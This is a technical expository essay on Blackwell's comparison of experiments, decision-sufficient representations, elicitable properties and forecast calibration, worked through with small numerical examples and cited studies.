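An agent with the erasing channel guesses blindly in 40% of cases and is wrong in half of them. If it can abstain for a penalty of 0.05, it abstains only in those cases and loses 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. An agent with the flipping channel always has a 10% chance of being wrong, so it always abstains and loses 0.05. The erasing channel gives the lower loss for abstention penalties between 0 and 0.25, and the flipping channel does for penalties between 0.25 and 0.5.

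Garbling explains the pattern. An agent can replace each erasure with a coin toss, which gives a channel that flips the bit with probability 0.2. It cannot reach 0.1 this way, because the original channel erases more than 20% of the time. In the other direction, no processing of the flipping channel's output can produce the certainty that an unerased bit provides.

The erasing channel also carries more information under every other non-trivial prior. Rauh and colleagues use the established term "more capable" for a channel with at least as much mutual information as another under all priors, and cite a 1975 result of Körner and Marton that a more capable channel need not be superior in the Blackwell order. A channel that is superior in the Blackwell order is always more capable, because garbling cannot increase mutual information. Mutual information is therefore a reliable test of whether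 a representation matches the data it was computed from, but not of which experiment is better when two experiments discard different things.

With only two states, it is enough to check problems with two actions. For example, the flipping channel does worse than the erasing one whenever the loss from a false alarm is more than three times the loss from a miss, even if the agent cannot abstain. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) explains that with three or more states, one experiment can be at least as good as another in every two-action problem but worse in a problem with more actions. It also shows that two experiments on three or more states may have no least informative experiment that is at least as good as both. An agent that wants the weakest replacement for either one may therefore find several candidates, none of which ranks above the others.

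### Repeated observations

Blackwell proved in 1951 that adding independent data preserves the sufficiency order. If P is sufficient for Q, meaning that Q is a garbling of P, then P together with an independent experiment is sufficient for Q together with the same experiment, and n repetitions of P are sufficient for n repetitions of Q. Blackwell wondered whether, conversely, one observation of P must be sufficient for one of Q if two observations of P are sufficient for two of Q.

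The two channels show that the answer is no. When the same bit is sent twice through each, the erasing channel loses it completely with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and otherwise the agent knows it. The flipping channel delivers two correct copies with probability 0.81, a split result with probability 0.18, and two wrong copies with probability 0.01. An agent with the erasing channel can reproduce these probabilities exactly. In the 16 cases out of 100 where both copies are missing, it reports a split in random order. In the 84 where it knows the bit, it reports two correct copies in 81, a split in 2, and two wrong copies in 1. Two uses of the erasing channel are therefore at least as good as two uses of the flipping channel in every decision problem, although neither channel ranks above the other after one use. If the agent only has to guess the bit, a second use lowers the error from 0.20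 to 0.08 with the erasing channel but leaves it at 0.10 with the flipping channel.

One might hope that, with enough repetitions, some list of information measures would settle every comparison. Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz conjectured such a list for experiments with many states. It includes all the relative entropies between pairs of states, which govern how quickly repeated observations tell the states apart, and a continuous family of related inequalities. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, refuted the conjecture with three states and two outcomes. The probabilities of the two outcomes are:

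| State | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/5, 4/5 | 2/5, 3/5 |
| 2 | 4/5, 1/5 | 11/15, 4/15 |

Every inequality in the list favors P, yet there is no n for which n observations of P are sufficient for n observations of Q. The proof uses prime factors. Each sequence of n outcomes has two likelihood ratios, state 1 to state 0 and state 2 to state 0. If Q's observations were a garbling of P's, the pair of ratios for each sequence from Q would have to be a weighted average of the pairs for sequences from P.

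All the pairs for P lie on one curve, where the two ratios multiply to (16/25)^n. If Q gives its second outcome every time, its ratios are (6/5)^n and (8/15)^n, which lie on the same curve. The curve bends toward the origin, so an average of different points on it always lies strictly above it. The pair for Q can therefore be an average of pairs for P only if it equals one of them. But the first ratio for P is always a power of 2 divided by 5^n, while the first ratio for Q is 6^n/5^n, whose numerator is divisible by 3, so the two can't be equal.

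### Coarse-graining

In the three-state example from Rauh and colleagues, the signal with less mutual information earned the higher reward. That signal is produced by coarse-graining the state before observing it. The states 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The original signal is a bit that equals 1 with probability 0 in state 0, 2/3 in state 1, and 1 in state 2. The coarse-grained signal merges states 0 and 1 and draws the bit from their average distribution, so its probabilities of a 1 are 1/3, 1/3 and 1. This reduces mutual information with the state from 0.66 to 0.31 bits.

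Now suppose one action earns 1 in state 1, another earns 1 in state 2, and neither earns anything in state 0. The best expected reward is 3/8 with the original bit and 1/2 with the coarse-grained one. The agent's choice matters only in states 1 and 2, and the original bit separates them poorly because it equals 1 with probability 2/3 in state 1 and probability 1 in state 2. Merging state 1 with state 0 lowers the 2/3 to 1/3, which makes states 1 and 2 easier to tell apart. Most of the information lost in the merge was about state 0.

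The result prompted a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, of whether the Blackwell order could serve as an account of knowledge. The order was appealing because it ranks information by its usefulness for all possible goals, which Shannon information does not measure. The discussion's example was a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner might switch it off after finding that it had acquired a sophisticated knowledge of human psychology. The owner would worry less if it had only stored recordings from which someone could in principle work out the same things.

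A commenter objected that the coarse-graining comparison changes the problem, because it compares two ways the world could generate an observation, whereas an agent deciding what to keep can only process the observation it already has. The objection is correct about memory. Coarse-graining acts on the state before the observation exists, but anything an agent computes from X is a garbling of X, so the example gives no reason to think that discarding data could improve a decision. The example is more relevant to choosing what to measure. Rauh and colleagues mention brain scans and gross domestic product as proxies that people use when the quantity of interest is hard to observe.

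The Blackwell order also cannot capture the distinction in the vacuum cleaner example. A raw recording ranks at least as high as any model computed from it, so a robot with only the recordings would count as knowing at least as much as one with the model. The commenter added that, for any piece of information, someone can construct a goal that makes it useful. If all goals are allowed, then no information counts as useless, so a narrower account would have to restrict the goals or the available computation.

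### Assumptions

The theorem assumes an agent that minimises expected loss. Blackwell showed that the order stays the same for an agent that chooses its rule in advance to minimise the expected loss in the worst state. The order changes in *Blackwell without Priors* (2025), where a decision maker with no known prior considers the worst case after observing the experiment's output. One experiment then ranks at least as high as another exactly when some linear transformation turns the first experiment's table into the second's. A garbling is a linear transformation with no negative entries, so dropping that restriction makes more pairs comparable. The erasing and flipping channels, which are not comparable in Blackwell's order, rank equally in this one because with two states each table is a linear transformation of the other.

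The agent must also update correctly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) finds that, among rules that distort Bayesian posteriors in the same way for every signal, only Bayes' rule ensures that more information never hurts and sometimes helps.

Computation is free. If an agent stores its data under a one-to-one encryption, the result is sufficient, however long it would take to decrypt.

Finally, the theorem requires that the loss depend only on the state and the action. Suppose an inspector has to say whether a part is faulty and also which of two equally accurate tests came out positive. The number of positives is still sufficient for the fault, but the inspector's loss now also depends on the data, and an agent that kept only the number will sometimes name the wrong test. The theorem applies if the state includes which test gave which result, but a sufficient representation then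 has to retain that information.

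## The least that one fixed loss requires

Blackwell's theorem requires a representation to retain so much because the later decision could be anything. Many agents know more about the decisions they will face. A spam filter, for example, has two actions and roughly the same losses every day, so it can safely discard anything about a message that would not change where the message goes.

Fix the joint distribution of the state S and the data X, and fix one loss. For each observation x that can occur, let A(x) be the set of optimal actions, meaning those with the smallest expected loss under the posterior given x. A representation T is decision-sufficient if some rule d that sees only T always chooses from this set:

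d(T(x)) ∈ A(x) for every x that can occur

Sevetlidis calls such representations Bayes-sufficient. In a finite problem, decision-sufficiency is the same as losing no value under this loss. Compared with an agent that has the full data, an agent using d falls short by

Σ over x of P(x) × (expected loss of d(T(x)) given x − smallest expected loss given x)

No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if d picks an optimal action after every observation.

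### Grouping observations by their best action

If each observation x has exactly one optimal action, a*(x), then a representation is decision-sufficient exactly when it never maps two observations with different optimal actions to the same value.

If T is decision-sufficient, the rule d must satisfy d(T(x)) = a*(x) for every x, so observations with different optimal actions have different values of T. Conversely, if observations with different optimal actions always have different values of T, then T(x) determines a*(x), and the agent can take that action. The label a*(X) is therefore decision-sufficient, and it is the coarsest such representation because it is a function of every other one. Sevetlidis calls it the Bayes quotient and proves the result for general data, including continuous data.

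The idea predates its name. *A partition-based similarity for classification distributions* (2020) described the grouping by best guess as a sufficient statistic for a fixed loss. In *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, Walsh (2026) derives the same grouping for models of cognition and calls it a familiar piece of decision theory.

Suppose that in the two-test example a false alarm has a loss of 3 and a missed fault a loss of 1. The agent should then declare a fault only if both tests are positive, so the coarsest decision-sufficient representation is the bit "both positive", which attains the full-data loss of 0.24. If a missed fault instead has a loss of 4 and a false alarm a loss of 1, the agent should declare a fault unless both tests are negative, and the bit "at least one positive" attains the full-data loss of 0.26. If the agent keeps the wrong bit for its loss function,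 its expected loss is 0.50 in either case, the same as with no data. An agent that doesn't know which of the two loss functions it will face therefore needs both bits. Together they give the number of positives, so in this example two yes-or-no decisions are enough to require full sufficiency.

An agent may need to keep more than its best guess and a confidence score, as a small counterexample from Walsh shows. Confidence is 0.90 in two situations, but the evidence comes from a clean source in one and a fragile source in the other. Acting is worth 0.50 with the clean source and −0.10 with the fragile one, while checking first is worth 0.35 in both. If the two situations are equally common, an agent that keeps only the confidence score should always check, for an average value of 0.35. If it also remembers the source, it can act when the source is clean and check when it is fragile, which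 raises the average to 0.425.

### Ties

An agent can merge observations whenever at least one action is optimal for all of them, even if their sets of optimal actions differ. Sevetlidis proves that a grouping is decision-sufficient exactly when every group has such a shared action.

For a fixed loss, there may be no unique minimum that an agent must retain. Suppose three observations have {a}, {a, b} and {b} as their sets of optimal actions. The agent can merge the second observation with the first and do a, or merge it with the third and do b. It cannot merge all three without losing value, because no action is optimal for both the first and the third. There are therefore two coarsest groupings that lose no value, and neither is a function of the other. A unique minimum would have to be a function of both, so it would merge all three observations and lose value.

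Guessing in the two-test example is a case of this kind. After two positives the only optimal guess is "faulty", after two negatives it is "sound", and after a split result both are optimal. The agent can therefore group each of the two possible split results with either the two positives or the two negatives. This gives four coarsest representations: "at least one positive", "both positive", the first test alone and the second test alone. All four have an error rate of 0.20, although they retain different information about the data.

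Observations can be grouped together without loss only if a single action is optimal for all of them. If three observations have the optimal sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, each pair shares an optimal action, but no action is optimal for all three. The smallest possible number of groups is the length of the shortest list of actions that includes an optimal one for every observation.

Walsh avoids the problem by fixing a tie-breaking rule in advance. The coarsest grouping is then unique again, but only because of that rule. If the rule is to answer "faulty" after a split result, the bit "both positive" fails Walsh's exact test even though it loses no value. Walsh therefore treats a loss of value as a separate and stronger condition than a change of action.

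A small change in accuracy also breaks an exact tie. If the second test is correct with probability 0.81 instead of 0.80, the agent should follow it whenever the two disagree, and the second test alone becomes the unique coarsest representation. Keeping the first test instead raises the probability of error only slightly, from 0.19 under the best rule to 0.20.

### Regions of belief, one for each action

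The grouping has a simple geometry. With two states, a posterior is a point on the line from 0 to 1. With three it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and with more states it is a point in a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of the triangle. At a posterior p, the expected loss of action a is

Σ over s of p(s) × loss(s, a)

which is linear in p. The posteriors at which a is at least as good as some other action b therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary. The region where a is at least as good as every alternative is an intersection of such half-spaces, so it is convex.

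When the agent guesses whether the part is faulty, the line has one cut, at 0.5. Penalizing false alarms more heavily moves the cut to 0.75. Adding an option to abstain at a loss of 0.1 to the guessing problem produces cuts at 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent abstains between them. The original guessing problem has a tie because a split result leaves the posterior exactly on the cut. With three states and the same loss for abstaining, the agent names a state only in a small triangle at each corner of the simplex and abstains in the remaining hexagon.

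Geometers call such a division a power diagram. *Bins* (2026) describes each cell as the set of points where one linear score is highest, and notes that cells may overlap where scores tie. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) proves that a finite division of the possible beliefs is the set of optimal-action regions for some loss if and only if it is a power diagram, so not every division can come from a loss.

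Convexity also shows why merging is harmless. The posterior of a merged group is a weighted average of its members' posteriors, so if those all lie in the same convex region, the merged posterior does too. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) uses the same argument to show that a sender can replace two messages with one if both lead the receiver to the same action.

### The number of actions as an upper limit

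An agent with k available actions needs at most k labels to minimize its expected loss under a known loss function, because it can store the action it intends to take. This holds however many states the world has and however detailed the data are. A sufficient representation of the previous section's ten tests of different accuracies needed 1,024 memory states, but two are enough for guessing whether the part is faulty when the priors are even. No record leaves the odds exactly even, and reversing every result inverts the odds, so 512 records favor a fault and 512 favor a sound part. Because the part is either faulty or sound, each two-action loss splits the ordered posteriors at no more than one point. It would therefore take 1,023 such losses, each separating a different pair of neighboring posteriors, to make all 1,024 memory states necessary.

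The limit restricts little when the agent has many actions to choose from. An agent that writes a paragraph has an enormous number, and one that reports a mean, a quantile or a whole distribution has infinitely many. The limit also applies only to storage, so the agent must still weigh all ten results correctly to produce its one bit. It must also have finished observing, since the bit may be a poor starting point if more data arrive.

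To keep only what one loss requires, an agent must know that loss before it discards anything. Soltanalian (2026), in *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, studies agents that learn their task only after compressing their data. In one example, the state is an endless sequence of fair coin tosses, and the data reveal the toss at position j with probability 1/j. All losses lie between 0 and 1. If the agent knows that its task will have at most d actions, it can remember what the data revealed about the first m positions and fall short of the full data's value by at most √d / (2√(m + 1)). For two actions and 9,999 positions, this bound is about 0.007. For any fixed d and any desired accuracy, one finite memory therefore suffices for every task with at most d actions.

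But no finite memory works for every number of actions at once. Suppose the task is to name the positions and values of k tosses, with a loss of 1 unless all k values are right. The data reveal infinitely many tosses, so if the permitted positions extend far enough, an agent with the full data almost always succeeds. An agent whose memory has K possible contents can give at most K different answers, each right with probability 1/2^k, so it succeeds with probability at most K/2^k. This bound approaches 0 as k grows.

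### Retaining more than the loss requires

A decision-sufficient representation must contain the grouping by optimal action, but it may contain much more. It is minimal only if it is equivalent to that grouping, and we cannot tell whether it is from the agent's decisions. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives the general construction. If we append any function of the data to a representation and the rule that chooses the action ignores it, every prediction stays the same, but the representation is no longer minimal.

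Soltanalian calculates the size of one such surplus. The data are two independent fair bits, and the only task is to predict the first. An agent stores an exact copy of the second bit and a copy of the first that is wrong 10% of the time. Its memory carries 1.53 bits of information about the data. The noisy copy alone carries 0.53 bits and gives equally good predictions, so exactly one bit of the stored information is unnecessary for the task.

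The theory does not determine whether a trained network will carry such a surplus, and Sevetlidis ran three experiments on the question. The simplest is a calculation with a known distribution. An input has a sign and one of five levels, and all ten combinations are equally likely. With a plus sign, the label is 1 with probability 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the level. With a minus sign, the corresponding probabilities are 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05.

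The best guess of the label depends only on the sign, so a system that keeps only the sign has the same error rate, 0.25, as one that keeps everything. Under log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label, the sign alone gives 0.562, while sign and level together give 0.504. In theory, adding an irrelevant coordinate with seven values does not change this loss. But when Sevetlidis estimated the probabilities from 10,000 examples, the extra coordinate raised the loss from 0.504 to 0.507, because there were 70 cells to estimate instead of ten.

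Sevetlidis then trained neural encoders on noisy continuous inputs generated from the same ten cells. Some encoders learned to output the best guess and others the probability, each with a narrow or a wide representation. After training, Sevetlidis froze the encoders and fitted probes, which are separate classifiers trained to recover a variable from the representation. The table gives the probes' average accuracy over 30 runs.

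| Encoder | Sign | All ten cells |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to guess, narrow | 1.000 | 0.212 |
| Trained to guess, wide | 1.000 | 0.373 |
| Trained on probabilities, narrow | 0.999 | 0.477 |
| Trained on probabilities, wide | 1.000 | 0.576 |
| Random and untrained, wide | 0.860 | 0.317 |

A probe that knew the sign and guessed among the five levels would identify the cell 20% of the time, so the narrow encoder trained to guess kept little more than its loss requires. The wide encoder kept more, although its training gave it no reason to keep the level. Input noise limits what any encoder could recover, so the 0.576 in the fourth row does not measure how far that encoder falls short of what log loss requires.

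The third experiment used photographs from iNaturalist, a platform where people record sightings of plants and animals. Sevetlidis chose 277 species in 106 genera and 40 families, with 30 training images per species, and trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained on the ImageNet collection. Each encoder learned to name either the species, the genus or the family. The wide representations had 512 dimensions and the narrow ones had 64.

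Probes recovered the species with accuracy 0.429 from the wide family encoder and 0.315 from the narrow one. They reached 0.462 on the network's representation before any of this training, and 0.542 on the wide species encoder. Learning to name only families therefore removed some information about species, and removed more when the representation was narrow. By this measure, the narrow encoder did no worse at its own task, since probes recovered the family with accuracy 0.823 from it and 0.789 from the wide one.

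Even the narrow family encoder was far from minimal. All species have the same number of test images, so a probe given only the family could predict one species per family and be right for 40 of the 277 species, an accuracy of 0.144. The measured accuracy was 0.315, more than twice that. This is unsurprising, because 64 continuous dimensions can hold much more than a choice among 40 families. The comparison with the theory is also loose, as Sevetlidis acknowledges by calling the taxonomy an analogue. Nobody knows the optimal action for each photograph, so the encoders may not be decision-sufficient. A probe's failure is also weaker evidence than its success, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot use.

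### Representations that are lossless for every loss

Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023), in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, consider the opposite case, in which one must choose the representation before knowing the loss. They call a representation universally lossless if it loses no value under any loss, and they prove that this is equivalent to sufficiency without assuming finitely many states or observations.

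Their proof shows that if a representation is not sufficient, there is some yes-or-no question about the state whose answer sometimes has a different probability given the representation than given the data. Under a two-action loss whose threshold lies between those probabilities, the best decision rule based on the representation has a higher expected loss than the best rule based on the data. Two-action problems are therefore always enough to detect whether a summary of the data has lost information about the state, though they are not enough to settle every comparison between experiments.

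Györfi and colleagues also bound the loss of value when a representation is not quite sufficient. If no loss exceeds c, the shortfall is at most

c × √(½ × [I(S; X) − I(S; T)])

with information measured in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. For the bit "at least one positive", the missing information is 0.13 bits, or 0.089 natural units. The bound is 0.21 for guessing, where the true shortfall is zero, and 0.63 when false alarms cost 3, where the true shortfall is 0.26. So the bound can be loose, but it covers all losses of a given size at once and requires no knowledge of which one the agent will face. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (2025) replaces mutual information with related quantities and obtains tighter bounds in some examples.

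An analyst often has only samples and wants to know whether some measured features can be dropped. For universal losslessness, Györfi and colleagues construct a test that, under a smoothness condition, makes only finitely many errors as the sample grows. Its threshold shrinks more slowly when the data have many dimensions. Testing for a single loss is easier. In *Distribution-free tests for lossless feature selection in classification and regression*, Györfi, Linder and Walk (2024) estimate the extra classification error directly from the labels of nearby examples. They accept the smaller set of features if the estimate is at most log n / √n for n examples, whatever the number of dimensions.

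That threshold is still generous at 0.092 for 10,000 examples, so the test would usually accept a set of features that raises the error rate by five percentage points. A set that passes for one loss may also leave out informative features. In the two-test example, an analyst could correctly find that either test is dispensable for guessing if the other is kept, but dropping both would raise the error rate from 0.20 to 0.50.

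## Which features of a distribution a loss can ask for

An agent's action is often a report, such as an estimate of how many hours a repair will take. Grouping observations by optimal action then puts together all those that lead to the same best report, so the agent has to retain one feature of its posterior. Depending on the loss, that feature may be the mean, the median or the entire posterior. A single loss can therefore require the agent to retain as much as all losses together would.

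Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, define a property as a function that assigns a value to each distribution. They call it elicitable if some loss makes that value the unique best report. If Γ is the property and p is the distribution of the state S, this means

Γ(p) = the only report r that minimises E[loss(S, r)] when S has distribution p

Sevetlidis applies the idea to representations. Under a loss that elicits a property Γ, a representation is decision-sufficient exactly when it determines the value of Γ for the posterior. It is minimal when that value also determines the representation.

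### Means, medians and whole distributions

Suppose a repair takes 1, 2 or 9 hours, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

Squared loss, (r − S)², elicits the mean. The expected loss is the variance of S plus (r − mean)², and only the second term depends on the report r. The best report is therefore the mean, 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7 hours.

Absolute loss, |r − S|, elicits the median. Raising the report slightly adds to the loss for every outcome at or below it and subtracts the same amount for every outcome above it. Raising it therefore lowers the expected loss as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, so the best report here is the median, 2 hours. If the loss weights overestimates three times as heavily as underestimates, the same argument gives the 25th percentile, 1 hour. The median is elicitable only among distributions with a single median, since otherwise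 several reports are equally good.

If the longest repair took 90 hours instead of 9, the mean would rise to 28 hours but the median would still be 2. An agent with absolute loss can merge two observations that lead to these two posteriors, but one with squared loss cannot.

Log loss, −log q(S) for a reported distribution q, elicits the whole distribution. Compared with reporting the true distribution p, reporting q raises the expected loss by

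Σ over s of p(s) × log(p(s) / q(s))

Because log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, the sum of p(s) log(q(s)/p(s)) over the outcomes with p(s) > 0 is at most the sum of q(s) − p(s) over the same outcomes, which is at most zero. The excess is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if q = p. The agent must report all three probabilities correctly to minimize its expected loss.

### The convexity test

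If one report is best under p and also under q, it is best under every mixture of the two. The proof takes one line. The expected loss of any report r under a mixture that gives p weight w is

w × (expected loss of r under p) + (1 − w) × (expected loss of r under q)

If a report minimises the expected loss under each of two distributions, it also minimises the expected loss under any mixture of them, because that loss is a weighted average of the two. If it is the only minimiser for each distribution, it is the only one for the mixture. The distributions that share a value of an elicitable property must therefore form a convex set. Frongillo and Kash credit this test to Osband.

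No loss can elicit the variance. If a repair is certain to take 1 hour, or certain to take 9 hours, the variance is 0. A loss that elicited the variance would make 0 the best report in both cases, and so also under an even mixture of them, but the mixture has variance 16.

An agent that stored only the variance of its posterior would have a related problem. It would store 0 whether it learned that the repair takes exactly 1 hour or exactly 9. If the two cases are equally likely, the variance of the repair time given only the stored 0 is 16. The mean doesn't have this problem, because any mixture of distributions with mean 3.7 also has mean 3.7.

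Passing the test does not guarantee that a property is elicitable. Frongillo and Kash give the example of the mode, which passes even though no loss elicits it for sufficiently rich families of continuous distributions.

Two numbers are enough to recover the variance. Let the agent report r₁ and r₂ under the loss

(r₁ − S)² + (r₂ − S²)²

Each term is a squared loss, so the best reports are the mean of S and the second moment, which is the mean of S². For the repair these are 3.7 and 25.9, so the variance is 25.9 − 3.7² = 12.21.

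### How many numbers a property needs

The elicitation complexity of a property is the smallest number of values an agent must report, under some loss that elicits them, for the property to be computable from the report. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the idea in 2008, and Frongillo and Kash generalised it. A property that no loss elicits can still have complexity 1. For example, the square of the mean on the outcomes −1, 0 and 1 fails the convexity test, so no loss elicits it, but the agent can report the mean, and squaring the report gives the property.

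Without a restriction, the definition would give every property complexity 1, because a single real number can encode an entire distribution in its digits. Frongillo and Kash therefore require that the distributions sharing a report be exactly those that satisfy a set of linear equations, one for each number in the report. For example, if the report is a mean of r, the equation is Σ p(s) × (s − r) = 0.

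With n possible outcomes, n − 1 numbers are always enough to determine any property of the distribution. The agent can report the probabilities of the first n − 1 outcomes, each scored by its own squared loss, and the last probability follows because they all sum to 1.

Lower bounds come from a result by Frongillo and Kash. They prove that, for any loss with a unique best report for each distribution, if an elicitable report R is enough to compute the smallest attainable expected loss, then R also determines the best report under that loss.

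Suppose instead that p and q give the same R but have different best reports. Since R determines the smallest attainable loss, that loss is the same under both; call it v. By the convexity test, any mixture of p and q also gives the same R, so its smallest attainable loss is also v. But no report is best for both p and q, so every report has an expected loss above v under the mixture, which is a contradiction.

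The variance is the smallest attainable expected squared loss, so any elicitable report that determines the variance must also determine the mean, and one number cannot determine both. On the outcomes −1, 0 and 1, the possible distributions form a triangle, and those with a given mean lie on a line across it. If one number were enough, the distributions sharing a report would also fill a line across the triangle, and the mean would have to be constant along that line. But the variance changes along a line of constant mean. When the mean is 0, for example, the variance ranges from 0, if the outcome is certainly 0, to 1, if −1 and 1 are equally likely. The variance therefore has complexity exactly 2.

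The same argument applies to Shannon entropy, which is the smallest attainable expected log loss. Log loss elicits the whole distribution, so a report that yields the entropy must also determine the whole distribution. The entropy therefore has complexity n − 1, even though it is a single number.

The probability of the most likely outcome is much easier to elicit. The agent names an outcome and a confidence r, and its loss is r² if it named the wrong outcome and r² − 2r if it named the right one. If the named outcome has probability c, the expected loss is r² − 2rc. This is smallest when r = c, where it equals −c², so the agent should name the most likely outcome and report its true probability. Two numbers are enough for any number of outcomes, although Frongillo and Kash relax their restriction slightly to include this case. Lambert and colleagues require each reported number to be elicitable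 separately, and under their definition the same property needs n − 1 numbers for n outcomes.

These counts refer to the outputs of a system trained by minimising a loss. A system can store an entropy in a single memory location, and a model with two outputs may have any number of parameters.

### One loss that requires the whole posterior

A fixed loss can let an agent discard information that another loss would need, but a strictly proper loss does not. A loss for reported probabilities is strictly proper if only the true distribution minimises its expected value, and log loss is an example. An agent that faces a strictly proper loss for S must retain its full posterior over S, which is a minimal sufficient representation, so decision-sufficiency and sufficiency coincide for such a loss.

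With two states, squared loss is strictly proper. If S is 1 for a faulty part and 0 for a sound one, the mean of S is the probability of a fault, which determines the whole distribution. In the two-test example, the best expected squared loss is 0.118 for an agent that keeps the number of positives, 0.150 for one that keeps the bit "at least one positive", and 0.160 for one that keeps only the first test. These representations were equally good for guessing. With three states numbered 0, 1 and 2, an agent facing squared loss still needs only the mean, but the mean no longer determines the distribution. A certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2 have the same mean, so the agent can merge them without increasing its expected loss.

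Even when the requirement to distinguish posteriors is strict, an agent could fail to distinguish many of them and still come very close to the best attainable result. If two equally likely observations lead to fault probabilities of 0.90 and 0.91, merging them raises the expected squared loss over those cases by only 0.005², or 0.000025.

### Bahadur's characterisation

Bahadur proved that a single decision problem can characterise sufficiency even if it doesn't require the agent to report probabilities. Under structural conditions that many estimation problems meet, T is sufficient if and only if, for every decision rule based on the full data, some rule based on T alone has an expected loss at least as low in every state.

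Comparing losses in every state is more demanding than comparing their averages under one prior. With even priors, an agent that keeps only the bit "at least one positive" guesses with an error rate of 0.20, the same as with the full data. But if only one part in five is faulty, an agent with the number of positives declares a fault after two positives and errs with probability 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.104. An agent with only the bit does best by calling every part sound, which gives an error probability of 0.20. Since changing the prior has the same effect as rescaling the loss in each state, matching one loss in every state amounts to matching a family of losses under one prior.

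If there are finitely many states and actions, and no action is best in two different states, then T must be sufficient to lose no decision value. Suppose T merges two observations whose likelihood ratios for some pair of states differ. As the posterior moves from certainty of one state to certainty of the other, the best action has to change somewhere. Some prior on those two states puts the posteriors after the two observations on opposite sides of such a change. No action is best after both, so an agent with only T has a higher average loss under that prior than one with the full observation, and must do worse in at least one of the two states. To avoid this loss, T must preserve the likelihood ratio for every pair of states, which makes it sufficient.

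Guessing the state meets this condition. So does estimating an unknown parameter under squared loss, since each parameter value has a different best estimate. The same argument works there because the best estimate changes whenever the posterior mean does. A loss that is zero for any estimate within some tolerance can violate the condition, and if one estimate is within tolerance of every possible value, the agent needs no data. A loss may also be the same for every action in some state. For example, if some parts are obsolete and will never be used, either verdict on them incurs no loss. The agent can then discard any evidence that only helps to identify obsolete parts, although a sufficient representation would keep it.

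Prediction problems are another exception, because the loss often depends on a future outcome and not directly on the parameter. Takeuchi and Akahira (1975) found in *Characterizations of Prediction Sufficiency (Adequacy) in Terms of Risk Functions* that a statistic can be good enough for all such losses without being sufficient in the ordinary sense. The earlier case of a broken third test is a simple example.

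### Rich losses and numerous losses

For two states, Csiszár proved in 1963 that a statistic is sufficient if it preserves the average of one strictly convex function of the likelihood ratio, provided that average is finite. Guessing problems correspond to piecewise linear convex functions, whose average changes only if the statistic merges likelihood ratios from both sides of a kink. For guessing among finitely many states, Morse and Sacksteder therefore compared the chance of a correct guess under many priors. Mussmann derived both results by one method and showed that a dense set of priors, one that comes arbitrarily close to every prior, is enough.

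Squared loss on a reported probability combines two-action losses at every threshold. Suppose a missed fault has loss 1 − t and a false alarm has loss t, so the agent should declare a fault when its probability exceeds t. If the agent reports probability r and acts on it at every threshold t between 0 and 1, its average loss is (1 − r)²/2 when the part is faulty and r²/2 when it is sound, which is half the squared loss. A merger that changes the best action over any range of thresholds therefore also raises the squared loss.

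In the earlier example of ten tests with different accuracies, it took 1,023 two-action losses to make all 1,024 memory states necessary, but squared loss on a reported probability is enough by itself. Conversely, an infinite set of losses may require only one bit of memory. In the two-test example with even priors, suppose a missed fault has a loss of 1 and a false alarm has a loss anywhere between 1 and 16. Throughout this range, the agent should declare a fault only after two positives, so it only needs to remember whether both tests were positive.

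## Calibrated forecasters and the order of refinement

When an agent reports a probability, recipients act on it without seeing the data behind it. The forecast is therefore a representation of the data, and Blackwell's order applies to it as to any other. But most users also take a forecast at face value, so its usefulness depends on whether it is calibrated as well as on how much information it carries.

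### Calibration

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe a forecaster of a yes-or-no event by w(p), the share of occasions on which the forecaster reports the probability p, and q(p), the frequency of the event on those occasions. The forecaster is calibrated if q(p) = p for every p in use. If a calibrated forecaster gives certain parts a 0.8 probability of being faulty, 80% of them turn out to be faulty, so users can use the forecasts without adjusting them.

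Calibration is a weak requirement, because a forecaster can meet it with little information. In the two-test example, half the parts are faulty, so a forecaster who ignores both tests and always reports 0.5 is calibrated. A forecaster who keeps only the first test's result and reports 0.8 or 0.2 is also calibrated, as is one who keeps the number of positives and reports 0.941, 0.5 or 0.059. Any agent that computes a correct posterior from the information it kept is calibrated, however much it discarded.

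### Refinement

To compare calibrated forecasters, DeGroot and Fienberg use garbling. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could generate B's from them with random noise. Formally, there must be probabilities h(y | x) of reporting y after A reports x such that, for every y,

Σ over x of h(y | x) × w_A(x) = w_B(y)

Σ over x of h(y | x) × x × w_A(x) = y × w_B(y)

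The first equation makes each forecast y appear as often as it does for B, and the second makes the new forecasts calibrated.

For calibrated forecasters, this is exactly Blackwell's order. Let μ be the overall frequency of faults. A calibrated forecaster reports x for a faulty part with probability x × w(x)/μ. Dividing the second equation by μ therefore gives the garbling condition for faulty parts. Subtracting the second equation from the first and dividing by 1 − μ gives the condition for sound parts.

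In the two-test example, the coin toss described earlier turns the forecasts 0.941, 0.5 and 0.059 into 0.8 and 0.2, each a weighted average of the forecasts it replaces. More generally, A is at least as refined as B exactly when A's forecasts are a mean-preserving spread of B's, meaning that they are distributed like B's forecasts plus noise that has mean zero given each of B's forecasts.

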